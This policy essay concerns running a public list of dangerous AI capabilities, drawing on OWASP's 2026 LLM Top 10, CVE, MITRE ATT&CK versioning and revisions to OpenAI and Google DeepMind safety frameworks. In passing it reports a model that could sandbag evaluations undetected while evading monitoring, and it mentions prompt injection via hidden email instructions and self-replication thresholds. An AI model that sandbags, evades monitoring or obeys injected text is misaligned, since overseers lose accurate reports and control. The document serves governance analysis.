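OWASP's list for language-model applications comes from its GenAI Security Project, which relies on volunteers and sponsorship. The project holds open meetings and names each initiative's leaders. OWASP (2026) reports contributions from hundreds of experts and more than 30,000 members, but the second figure counts members on LinkedIn, so it measures interest rather than how many people did the work.

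The sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI at the gold level and Evoke Security and Mondoo at the silver level. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is also chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, said in the same release that the third-place entry, excessive agency, "tells enterprises where to start". A security vendor generally gains when a list makes its speciality look urgent, so Zenity presumably benefits from that ranking. None of this shows that sponsors influenced the ranking, and the incident data also supported the rise of excessive agency.

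The 2026 edition has these ten entries.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text, images or audio that the model reads change its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, and does damage with them |
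| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from elsewhere is compromised |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or with the model itself |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests set off expensive computation |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A false but convincing answer influences a person or another program |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to hide |
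| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the databases that supply the model with relevant text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents, of which its automatic classifiers identified 6,639 (86%) as detailed enough to sort. The community vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the incidents to move an entry only when they differed widely from the vote, and not to determine the whole ranking.

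Practitioners' votes and the incident count differed very widely on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, and it stayed there, though it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count. Misinformation rose two places as a result, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls "probably still conservative".

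The weights alone can't explain that result. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would have scored 2 if it came second on both, and would have taken first place. For prompt injection to stay first, OWASP must have used a finer measure than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote, or adjusted for the missing incidents. Either could be reasonable. Maintainers of a capability list that uses such a formula should publish the raw scores as well as the weights, so that sceptics can recalculate the ranking with 50/50 weights and see what changes.

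### When few incidents mean good defences

OWASP discounts the low count because of what it calls the "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates a risk that security teams are spending real money to reduce.

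The reasoning is familiar from medicine. Few people catch measles in a town where nearly everyone has had the vaccine, but that doesn't mean measles is harmless. Doctors can check this by counting the cases in towns where fewer people are vaccinated.

Prompt injection allows a similar check. If defences explain the low incident count, then applications without them should suffer many more successful attacks, testers who switch the defences off should get in easily, and logs should show many blocked attempts. If none of that turned up, people would be using the argument to protect a favourite entry. Without such a test, people could make the argument about anything and nobody could refute it. A volunteer who had spent three years on vector databases could also attribute the modest number of incidents there to excellent defences.

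Some of OWASP's own people have cast doubt on how good the defences are. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. These statements make it less likely that defences are the whole explanation. Defences could still have had an effect, because a company can limit the damage from an injection without stopping it. For example, an assistant that has been fooled can't empty a database it has no permission to open.

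Another possibility is that the incidents are in the data under other names. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and the model then leaks a customer's records, a classifier could file the incident under the method, prompt injection, or under the harm, disclosure of sensitive information. The choice of databases also matters. ReversingLabs reports that the project drew on public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. A chatbot's false answer fits easily into the second kind, which may be part of why misinformation scored so high.

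So the defense effect is a good reason to keep prompt injection on the list, but a weaker reason to keep it first, because it explains why the count is too low but not by how much.

A capability list would constantly face the same argument. If nobody has used a model to make a biological weapon, that could be because developers' safeguards work, because the models aren't capable enough, or because few people have tried. Testers can separate the first explanation from the second by switching the safeguards off, as OpenAI does with the version of its model that almost never refuses. If maintainers keep an entry that has no recorded incidents, they should therefore cite such a test or say that none exists. Ranking entries gave OWASP the most trouble, but a capability list doesn't need a ranking, so nobody would have to vote on whether cyberattacks are worse than pandemics.

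### The CVE funding scare

CVE, the catalogue that numbers vulnerabilities in particular products, came within a day of losing its funding contract in April 2025. Security teams around the world use those numbers to decide what to repair. In a letter to the CVE board that became public on 15 April, Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, warned that MITRE's contract to run CVE and related programmes, including CWE, would expire on 16 April.

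CISA, which pays for the work, extended the contract by 11 months that night, and the service never stopped. The agency later said the problem had been contract administration rather than a lack of money. That is not very comforting, because it means a catalogue that much of the world relied on nearly lost its operator over paperwork at one agency. Several members of the CVE board announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to end the programme's dependence on a single government sponsor.

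As of December 2026, CVE still appears to depend on CISA. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June lawmakers were preparing an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write the agency's role into law. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Even if the amendment passes, Congress would generally still have to approve a budget for that role separately.

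DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reports that CISA officials warned against a law with rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt. Meanwhile, in September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE's data. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, says experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. A new framework for the programme followed, and in November *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examined what it would mean for businesses.

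A capability list would be much smaller than CVE, with dozens of entries instead of hundreds of thousands, and a few full-time editors could probably run it. Most of the money would go to expert reviewers and the secure handling of restricted tests. The total would be low enough for several funders to share, so the list should not rely on one. Its licence should let another organisation copy the list and continue it if the host fails. If lawmakers want to protect the list by statute, they should specify the host's duties and funding without dictating the entries.

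### Five possible hosts

Whoever hosts the list needs evidence about what the models can do, and most of that evidence belongs to the companies that build them. These companies see a model months before anyone else, know how hard their testers tried to draw out its capabilities, and can read the logs of attempted misuse. They may also have to delay a release if a capability has crossed a threshold. Each possible host deals with this conflict of interest differently.

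| Host | Access to evidence | Independence | Money | International acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, such as MITRE or METR | By agreement with developers | Good, if no funder dominates | Grants and contracts, which can stop | Depends on where it sits and who funds it |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Best | Poor | Ample | Weak outside its members' home country |
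| Government AI institute | Good, and sometimes backed by law | Independent of developers, exposed to politics | Public budget | Good among allies, poor among rivals |
| University, such as MIT | Mostly published work | Good | Research grants, usually for a few years | Fairly good |
| Standards body, such as ISO | Whatever its committee members bring | Mixed, since companies supply many of the experts | Stable | Best |

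Governments have the strongest claim to the restricted material. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and evaluate models itself. But in 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American government dropped "Safety" from the name of its own. Elected governments are entitled to change their priorities, but if they controlled the list, an entry on persuasion, for example, could be added or removed after an election. It is also hard to imagine China's regulators adopting a list that an American agency could edit at will.

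A standards body such as ISO is best placed to publish a list that laws can cite without appearing to defer to a foreign government, because its members are national standards organisations, including those of the United States, China and most European countries. But ISO normally takes years to agree on a standard, and it sells many of its documents, which is a problem for a list meant to be public. A community project can work faster, so it makes sense for the community to keep a working version and for the standards body to adopt a copy every so often. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security written by volunteers and selected experts, has by its own account shaped both the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act.

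A university could start the list well but would struggle to maintain it. Researchers have the independence and patience to write careful definitions, and the MIT AI Risk Repository shows that a small team can gather a great deal of published material. But academics advance by publishing new work, so they have little career incentive to keep revising old entries. A repository can also easily lose its editors when a grant runs out or a doctoral student graduates.

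That leaves non-profits and the industry itself.

### Should the developers run it?

There is a serious case for letting AI developers write the list and pay for it. They know the most, and an outside editor who has never tried to elicit a capability from a model may well write a definition that nobody can test. Developers could easily afford to fund the whole list. They would also be more likely to use entries they had helped to write, and the list would have little practical use if no developer reported against it.

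The CVE system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities offers a precedent. It allows hundreds of organisations, including Microsoft and Google, to assign numbers to vulnerabilities in their own products. Companies do this because customers expect it and because an outside researcher may publish the flaw anyway. AI developers have also sometimes reported unwelcome findings. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

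The precedent is weaker than it looks, however. When Microsoft numbers a flaw in Windows, it applies the definition of "vulnerability" in CVE's rules, whereas a developer in charge of a capability list would write the definitions and also report against them. Outside checks are also weaker in AI, since anyone with a copy of Windows can look for flaws in it, but only people the developer chooses can test an unreleased model.

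The two industries also have opposite incentives. Most of the companies advising on ATT&CK sell protection, so if they have a bias, it is probably towards more entries and more alarming ones. AI developers have reason to want fewer entries, with higher thresholds, though they might support an entry that mainly burdened a competitor, such as one aimed at models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that sell evaluations have the same incentive as the security vendors, so putting them in charge of the list instead could bias it towards more entries.

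Even honest developers would tend to produce a short list if they had to agree on it, because any one of them could keep an entry off. For example, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the Frontier Model Forum's three domains of consensus. The Forum's document is a useful record of what developers agree on, and it would make a good first submission to a list maintained by someone else.

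A non-profit with several funders seems the best host. Developers would submit evidence and comment on drafts. Government institutes would check the restricted evidence, since they already have staff with clearances. A standards body could adopt a stable version for use in laws and contracts, and universities could supply reviewers. But a non-profit can't compel anyone to give it evidence, and a developer that dislikes an entry could stop cooperating. The rules therefore have to leave developers worse off if they withhold evidence than if they take part.

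### Rules for running the list

The numbers in these rules are starting points, and the host should expect to adjust them after a year or so.

1. Anyone may propose an entry or a change. The proposal must include a definition, a path to harm with steps that an expert could dispute, and either some evidence or the note "no accepted test". It gets a public number at once, and the editors must accept it for review or reject it with reasons within 30 days. If the details are dangerous, the editors publish only the number and a general subject, and vetted reviewers read the rest.

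2. A panel of nine votes on entries. Four members are specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, two come from independent testing organisations, two from government institutes in different countries, and one from an organisation that has to live with the risks, such as a hospital group. Five votes are enough to add an entry, while removing or narrowing one takes seven. The difference is deliberate, since an unnecessary entry wastes some testers' time and a missing one could leave a danger unexamined. An entry creates no legal duty until a regulator separately decides to adopt it.

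3. Developers have two seats on the panel without votes. They see drafts 30 days before a decision, and their written replies appear beside the entry. This gives them about as much formal power as the members of the ATT&CK council have. Excluding only the developer whose model is closest to a threshold wouldn't work, because the leading developers are often close to the same ones.

4. Every panel member publishes all jobs, shares, grants and contracts from the past three years that connect them with a developer, a testing company or a funder of the list. Members with a direct interest leave the vote. In particular, nobody may vote on whether their own organisation's test counts as accepted evidence.

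5. An objection that relies on unpublished evidence counts only if vetted reviewers have seen that evidence. A developer may keep its results secret, but it can't also use them to block an entry. If it declines to share them, the entry records that the editors asked and when.

6. The host publishes every vote by name. Any member who loses may add a dissent of up to 300 words, which stays in the entry's history. OWASP's ranking shows why this is worth the space. Larry Maccherone, who founded the company Lumenize, argues that restricting an AI agent also restricts its ability to find and close its own security gaps. Whether or not that is right, it bears on how to read the entry on excessive agency, and a reader of that entry should be able to find it without coming across an article in the trade press.

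7. Anyone affected by a decision may appeal within 60 days, on the grounds of a factual error, an undeclared interest or a breach of these rules. Three people who took no part in the vote hear the appeal and publish their reasons within another 60 days. The entry stays in force during that time with the label "under appeal", so that a company can't use an appeal to get past a release date. The appeal panel can send a decision back for a new vote but can't rewrite the entry itself.

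8. No funder supplies more than a fifth of the budget, and all developers together supply no more than two-fifths, paid into a common fund for at least three years at a time. The host keeps a year's costs in reserve and names in advance the organisation that will take over the list if it has to close.

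## Changing the list without breaking its users

Once people have cited an entry, its maintainers can no longer change it freely. Suppose a laboratory has filed forty results under DC-0017, and a hospital's contract with an AI supplier refers to the same entry. If the panel narrows the definition, the results and the contract will still cite DC-0017 but may no longer match its text. The maintainers can't edit those documents and usually won't know they exist, but they can make each change so that a stranger can work out years later what an old citation meant.

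### Eight operations

The table shows how a capability list could handle the eight most common changes.

| Operation | Identifier | Records that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The new entry takes the next unused number | Unaffected, but older reports have no result for the new capability |
| Rename | Stays the same | Still correct, and easier to find if the entry lists its old name |
| Narrow | Changes if any past result could now be wrong | Positive results need checking |
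| Split | The old number retires and each part gets a new one | Someone has to decide which part each result supports |
| Merge | The old numbers retire and the combined entry gets a new one | Can move automatically, with some loss of detail |
| Deprecate | Retires without a replacement | Still readable, but with no current entry to move to |
| Revoke | Retires in favour of a named replacement | A program can follow the pointer to the replacement |
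| Restore | The retired number becomes active again | Current again, if the definition is the same |

Narrowing an entry can easily make old results wrong. DC-0017 covers flaws in source code and in compiled programs. If the editors limited it to source code, a model that had only found flaws in compiled programs would wrongly keep its positive result. Negative results would stay correct, since a model that found neither kind of flaw didn't find flaws in source code. When an entry is widened, positive results stay correct, but "not shown" results go out of date because nobody tested for the added part.

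In ATT&CK, MITRE revokes an entry when another replaces it and deprecates an entry when nothing does. An entry that is merged or moved needs a pointer to only one successor, but an entry that is split needs a pointer to each of its successors. MITRE also uses the term "deletion" for entries that no longer appear in the data at all. A capability list should never remove entries this way.

Even MITRE hasn't always kept deprecation and revocation separate. In October 2020 it deprecated all of PRE-ATT&CK, a separate collection on what attackers do before they break in, and rewrote each entry's description to include its new location. A program needs that location in its own field, because the description is written for people to read.

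### ATT&CK splits a tactic

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix had a tactic called Defense Evasion (TA0005). MITRE defined it as avoiding detection, which included switching off security software and disguising malicious files. It had grown to 47 techniques, according to the copy of MITRE's data in Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*.

Defenders respond differently to the two kinds of behaviour. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for handling security alerts, explains that a sign of hiding calls for a search, while a disabled defence calls for immediate containment. A label that covered both didn't help an analyst choose between these responses.

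D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that MITRE presented a plan at its ATT&CK conference to deprecate TA0005 in favour of two new tactics. But when MITRE made the split in version 19, it reused TA0005 for one of them, Stealth, in which the adversary tries to hide and pass for normal activity. The other, Defense Impairment, covers breaking the defences. It has a new identifier, TA0112, and MITRE currently lists 18 techniques under it.

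Suppose an intruder disguises a malicious file and then switches off the antivirus software, setting off one alert for each action. In March 2026, both alerts came under TA0005. In June, the first would still come under TA0005, but the second would come under TA0112. For the same attack, the number of TA0005 alerts would fall from two to one, and the number of tactics counted would rise from one to two.

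*Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic's guide for users of its security-monitoring software, explains that each alert stores its own copy of the ATT&CK labels, so an alert from before the change keeps the old meaning of TA0005. A saved search for TA0005 can therefore return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. The meaning changes for each detection rule when a company updates it, which may be well after the release, so two companies comparing their figures could have breaks in different months.

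Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together to cover both old and new alerts. This covers nearly all of the old category, but some techniques moved to other tactics, such as Lateral Movement, so the totals won't match exactly. Searching by the name "Defense Evasion" is no safer than searching by number, because MITRE's matrix for phones also has a tactic with that name, TA0030.

There is a reasonable case for MITRE's decision to let Stealth keep the number TA0005. Much of the old tactic stayed in Stealth, and rules that used TA0005 kept working. If Stealth had received a new number, those rules would have stopped matching anything. But their owners would probably have noticed that, whereas a chart that still works and shows fewer attacks could mislead people for months. Elastic still flagged every rule that used the old meaning, so its customers had to deal with the change anyway.

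MITRE mostly followed a stricter practice for the techniques themselves. It merged Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new entry, T1685, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new numbers. D3 Security reports that MITRE published a crosswalk in two machine-readable formats, with labels such as "Merged into new technique". MITRE also moved its own case records. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), the page for T1685, includes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity network, although it gives the entry's creation date as April 2026.

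T1211 is an exception. It was renamed from Exploitation for Defense Evasion to Exploitation for Stealth but kept its number, while a new entry, T1687, covers exploits that damage defences. D3 Security advises users to review each of their T1211 rules and decide whether the attacker was hiding something or breaking something.

Some entries got new numbers even though their subject stayed the same. Impersonation was T1656 and Email Spoofing was T1672. MITRE placed both under a new technique, Social Engineering (T1684), and since a sub-technique's number begins with its parent's, they became T1684.001 and T1684.002. All nine revocations in the matrix for industrial control systems happened the same way. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs with private companies, compares versions 18 and 19 and lists impersonation and email spoofing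 under "Added Techniques". Anyone using that list to measure how fast attackers develop new techniques would mistakenly count these two very old ones.

CWE avoids this because its numbers don't encode the hierarchy, so CWE-121 can move to a different parent and remain CWE-121. Capability identifiers shouldn't encode the hierarchy either. If "CYBER-3.2" turned out to belong under autonomy, the editors would have to either keep a misleading identifier or assign a new one.

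### CWE changes its format

When MITRE released CWE 5.0 in October 2026, it kept the identifiers the same but changed the format of the data file that security tools read. For example, the switch from "category" to "grouping" also applies inside the file, so a program that looks for "Category" will find nothing.

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports major changes to 1,179 entries in this release, only minor changes to nine and none to 259. Most of the changes probably come from the new structure, such as the field for dimensions, since MITRE is very unlikely to have reconsidered the meaning of 1,179 entries at once. But somebody with results filed under 50 CWE numbers needs to know which of them have changed meaning, and the total doesn't show that. CWE's separate flag for changes of meaning is much more useful here than the word "major".

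MITRE prepared users for the change fairly well. It published a draft of the format with sample data on 3 September, almost eight weeks before the release, and sent a second notice on 5 October. On release day it also published version 4.21, which has parallel content in the old format. MITRE plans to continue the 4.x series for organisations that aren't ready to move.

The old format can't hold everything, so 4.21 includes some of the new information only as notes or in a reduced form. That is tolerable for a description of a weakness but would be more dangerous for test results. Suppose a capability list at first allowed only "shown" and "not shown" and later added "cannot rule out". A converter for the old format might turn the new value into "not shown", and an overseer using old software would see a reassuring result that no tester had reported. The converter should instead leave the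 result blank and attach a note.

Parallel releases also cost money, since the editors have to produce and check everything twice. A host with three or four staff could probably manage this for a year, but it should announce the end date at the start, because otherwise some users will never switch to the new version.

### When the identifier is a rank

As with its web list, OWASP numbers the entries in its list for language-model applications by rank, from LLM01 to LLM10. As a result, LLM03 has referred to three different risks.

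| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |

If a company reports "no LLM03 findings" from an audit without giving the year of the list, readers can't tell whether the auditors looked for tampered training data, a compromised component or a model with too many permissions. A chart of LLM03 findings from 2023 to 2026 would be meaningless because it would combine counts of different risks.

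Real Python's glossary entry *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP kept all ten categories in the 2026 edition but moved eight of them, so eight numbers now refer to different categories. OWASP also widened one entry, now called hidden context exposure, to cover any context that the user isn't supposed to see. An application that passed in 2025 could fail in 2026 without any change to its code, because testers would now also look for leaked tool descriptions. Giving each entry a permanent number and its own version history would make such changes easy to trace.

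Ranks suit a list meant to raise awareness, since "number one" is easier to remember than an arbitrary code. But OWASP could give each risk a permanent identifier and print its rank in an extra column. A capability list has no ranking, so it would lose nothing by using serial numbers.

### Change records and versions of single entries

MITRE publishes two records of changes with each ATT&CK release. One shows people the old and new wording side by side, and the other is a JSON file that programs can read. A laboratory with 4,000 results could compare such a file with its own database to find the few dozen results that someone should review.

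Each ATT&CK entry also has its own version number, separate from the release number. The entry for Application Log Content, a kind of evidence that defenders collect, went from 2.0 to 3.0 in April 2026 and to 3.1 in October. If MITRE only fixes a typo or a broken link, it calls the change a patch and keeps the same version number.

A capability list should define major and minor changes by their effect on existing results, whereas MITRE's release notes define them by which part of the version number changes. A change from 1.0 to 2.0 could mean that the entry has stricter evidence requirements and its old results need to be reviewed, while a change from 1.0 to 1.1 could mean that the editors added an example or a new test. Then a reader who finds "DC-0017, version 1.0" in a report and sees that the current version is 1.4 can use the result as it stands.

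Keeping old entries also lets editors reverse a decision to retire one. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique in the phone matrix, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11, in 2022. Editors of a capability list might similarly retire an entry because ordinary software had become just as good at the task, and restore it when a new kind of model did much better. The entry's history should then show the years when it was inactive, so that readers don't mistake the lack of results from those years for evidence that models lacked the capability.

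### Four rules and what they cost

The first rule is never to reuse an identifier for a new meaning. An entry needs a new identifier if a result filed correctly under the old definition could be wrong under the new one. MITRE would have had to retire both TA0005 and T1211 under this rule.

This rule creates work for users. Everyone who cites the old number has to act, even if the change doesn't affect their results, and a series of figures that has run for years ends. Editors may also leave a poor definition alone rather than annoy hundreds of people by replacing it. One remedy is to mark new entries as provisional for their first two releases. The rule would still apply, but fewer people would be relying on an entry before the editors had found its worst problems.

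When maintainers widen an entry, its old positive results remain true, so it can keep its number. They should still give it a new major version and mark earlier "not shown" results as covering only part of the widened entry.

The second rule is to cite the version with the identifier. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1562 Impair Defenses*, which links that technique to security controls, can still be understood after MITRE retired the technique because the Center files its links by ATT&CK version. The rule adds only a few characters to a laboratory report, but it has a bigger drawback in a law or contract, where a duty that refers to version 1.0 keeps that version's definition until somebody amends it. Leaving the version out would be worse, because a vote of the list's panel could then change a company's legal duties.

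The third rule is to publish a crosswalk with every release. This takes a few hours for renamed and merged entries. A split is harder because the crosswalk can show that DC-0017 has become two entries, but not which one an old result supports. Only someone with the test notes can decide that, and for a restricted biology test it may have to be the original laboratory. If the notes are gone, the accurate label for the result is "filed before the split".

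The editors also can't update links other people have made to their list. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* compares version 20 of ATT&CK with the Center's mapping to a US government catalogue of security controls. Of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques, 144 aren't in the mapping. Some of these are probably newer than the mapping, and a crosswalk can't help with a capability that nobody has mapped.

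The fourth rule is to keep retired entries readable. This clutters the list, and people may go on using retired entries by mistake. MITRE made a sensible compromise in August 2022, when it removed deprecated entries from the ATT&CK website's search results but left them in the data, where someone with an old identifier can still look them up. A capability list needs one exception, for entries retired because their text would help an attacker. The editors should keep the number, name, dates and reason public and move the rest to the restricted annex.

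### A trend that comes from a split

Suppose a government institute tests ten models and records 20 positive results, eight of them under DC-0017. The editors then split DC-0017 into DC-0051 (finding flaws in source code) and DC-0052 (finding flaws in compiled programs). All eight models can do the first, and six can also do the second. The next year the institute tests the same ten models, whose abilities have not changed.

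| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| DC-0017, finding flaws | 8 | Retired |
| DC-0051, in source code | No entry | 8 |
| DC-0052, in compiled programs | No entry | 6 |
| All other entries | 12 | 12 |
| Total positive results | 20 | 26 |
| Average per model | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Models that can find flaws of either kind | 8 | 8 |

The average number of dangerous capabilities per model has risen by 30%, which would alarm readers if it were reported in the news. If the editors had instead kept the number DC-0017 for compiled programs, as MITRE kept TA0005 for Stealth, the count for DC-0017 would have fallen from eight to six, which could have been reported as a 25% improvement.

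The last row gives the right comparison, but an outsider can't always calculate it. Adding eight and six gives 14, which is more than the number of models. From those two totals alone, the number of models that can find at least one kind of flaw could be eight, nine or ten, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To get the true figure, a reader needs each model's results as well as the crosswalk.

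## What changed in the developers' own lists

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks since first publishing them. They explain at least the larger changes, but to find out what happened to a particular entry, a reader usually has to compare two long texts clause by clause.

### From OpenAI's first version to its second

OpenAI (2023) began with four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. Version 2, from April 2025, has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories. The Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds. This crosswalk shows where each original category went.

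| 2023 | April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity (tracked) | Kept, with reworded thresholds |
| CBRN: chemical and biological | Biological and Chemical (tracked) | Split from CBRN |
| CBRN: nuclear and radiological | Nuclear and Radiological (research) | Split from CBRN, moved down a tier |
| Model autonomy: AI research | AI Self-improvement (tracked) | Split from model autonomy |
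| Model autonomy: survival and replication | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (research) | Split from model autonomy, moved down a tier |
| Model autonomy: long series of actions | Long-range Autonomy (research) | Split from model autonomy, moved down a tier |
| Persuasion | None | Removed |
| Deception tests, filed under persuasion | Undermining Safeguards (research), in part | No stated successor |
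| Social engineering tests, filed under persuasion | Long-range Autonomy (research), in part | No stated successor |
| None | Sandbagging (research) | Added |

Dividing model autonomy made the list clearer. A model could be an excellent research engineer and still be unable to keep itself running on rented servers, so the two abilities need different tests. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation. It added that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, and that its accounts of how the other two parts of model autonomy could lead to harm were not yet mature.

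The split also removed a reason to stop development. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that was still at the critical level after safeguards. A model could reach the critical level for autonomy by surviving and replicating in the wild with minimal instruction, by copying itself out of OpenAI's systems, or by doing AI research without people. Only the last of these still has a Critical threshold. If a model learned to replicate, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, which would mean writing the thresholds after the model already existed.

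The threshold for AI research also became harder to reach. In 2023, OpenAI's example of critical ability was a model that could find and validate a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its Tracked Categories because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Its analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe, so it promised to prioritize research on them. Someone who read only the names of the Tracked Categories would probably conclude that nuclear risks were less severe.

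OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying that they had played no operational part in the work. This is a little surprising, because the 2023 rules let it release a model only if the model rated medium or lower after safeguards. Under version 2, it can release a model with High capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

### What the change log leaves out

Version 2 ends with a change log of twelve items. It covers the large changes fairly well, but several smaller ones are missing.

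One change missing from the log concerns biology. In 2023 a model reached the high level if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI regarded that as an early sign of worse to come. In version 2, the High threshold covers only help for novices with known threats. Help for experts counts only at Critical, where the new threat must be highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert create a weak new pathogen would therefore have crossed a threshold in 2024 but might cross none today.

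The log also omits deception and social engineering. In 2023 OpenAI listed its tests of both under persuasion, so they lost their category when it removed persuasion. Deception reappears as an example under Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering reappears in parentheses in the definition of Long-range Autonomy. These placements may be sensible, but readers have to search the text to find them.

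A third change affects how hard testers try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. The 2023 framework called for tests on versions of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. In the log's item on elicitation, OpenAI describes the new text as "more detail". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the change to fine-tuning and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was pleased overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

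*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique written at the time, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also found that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance, so the framework had little force as a commitment even though its capability categories were clearer.

### Persuasion and manipulation

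OpenAI's 2023 list set high and critical levels for persuasion. A model was at the high level if its content could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone like a national political leader. At the critical level, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

Sixteen months later OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said that its rules already prohibited using its products for political manipulation, that it investigated misuse such as influence operations, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the source of content. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, but did not specify which of the five it failed. It most likely failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible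 to remedy, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it.

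An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer category than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion is also dual-use. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

Etzioni's objection doesn't fully answer OpenAI's argument, because a model can become much more persuasive without anyone showing that it could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Bogen's objection is harder to answer. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed persuasion because it was a poor category or because its models were getting close to the threshold.

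Google DeepMind made the opposite change five months later, in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes this level as covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company had been studying how AI systems manipulate people and wanted to use that research.

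Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and concludes that very costly security isn't justified. OpenAI made a similar point about society's role, but treated it as a reason to take the capability off its list rather than to apply lighter safeguards. Google DeepMind's approach is better for a public list, because an entry can record that a capability exists even if the right response to it is modest. However, Google DeepMind labels its manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

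The entries also differ in scope. OpenAI's persuasion category included honest argument, such as a good newspaper opinion piece, whereas Google DeepMind's category covers manipulation in particular settings. A crosswalk should mark them as overlapping rather than equivalent, because a model could be very persuasive without being especially manipulative.

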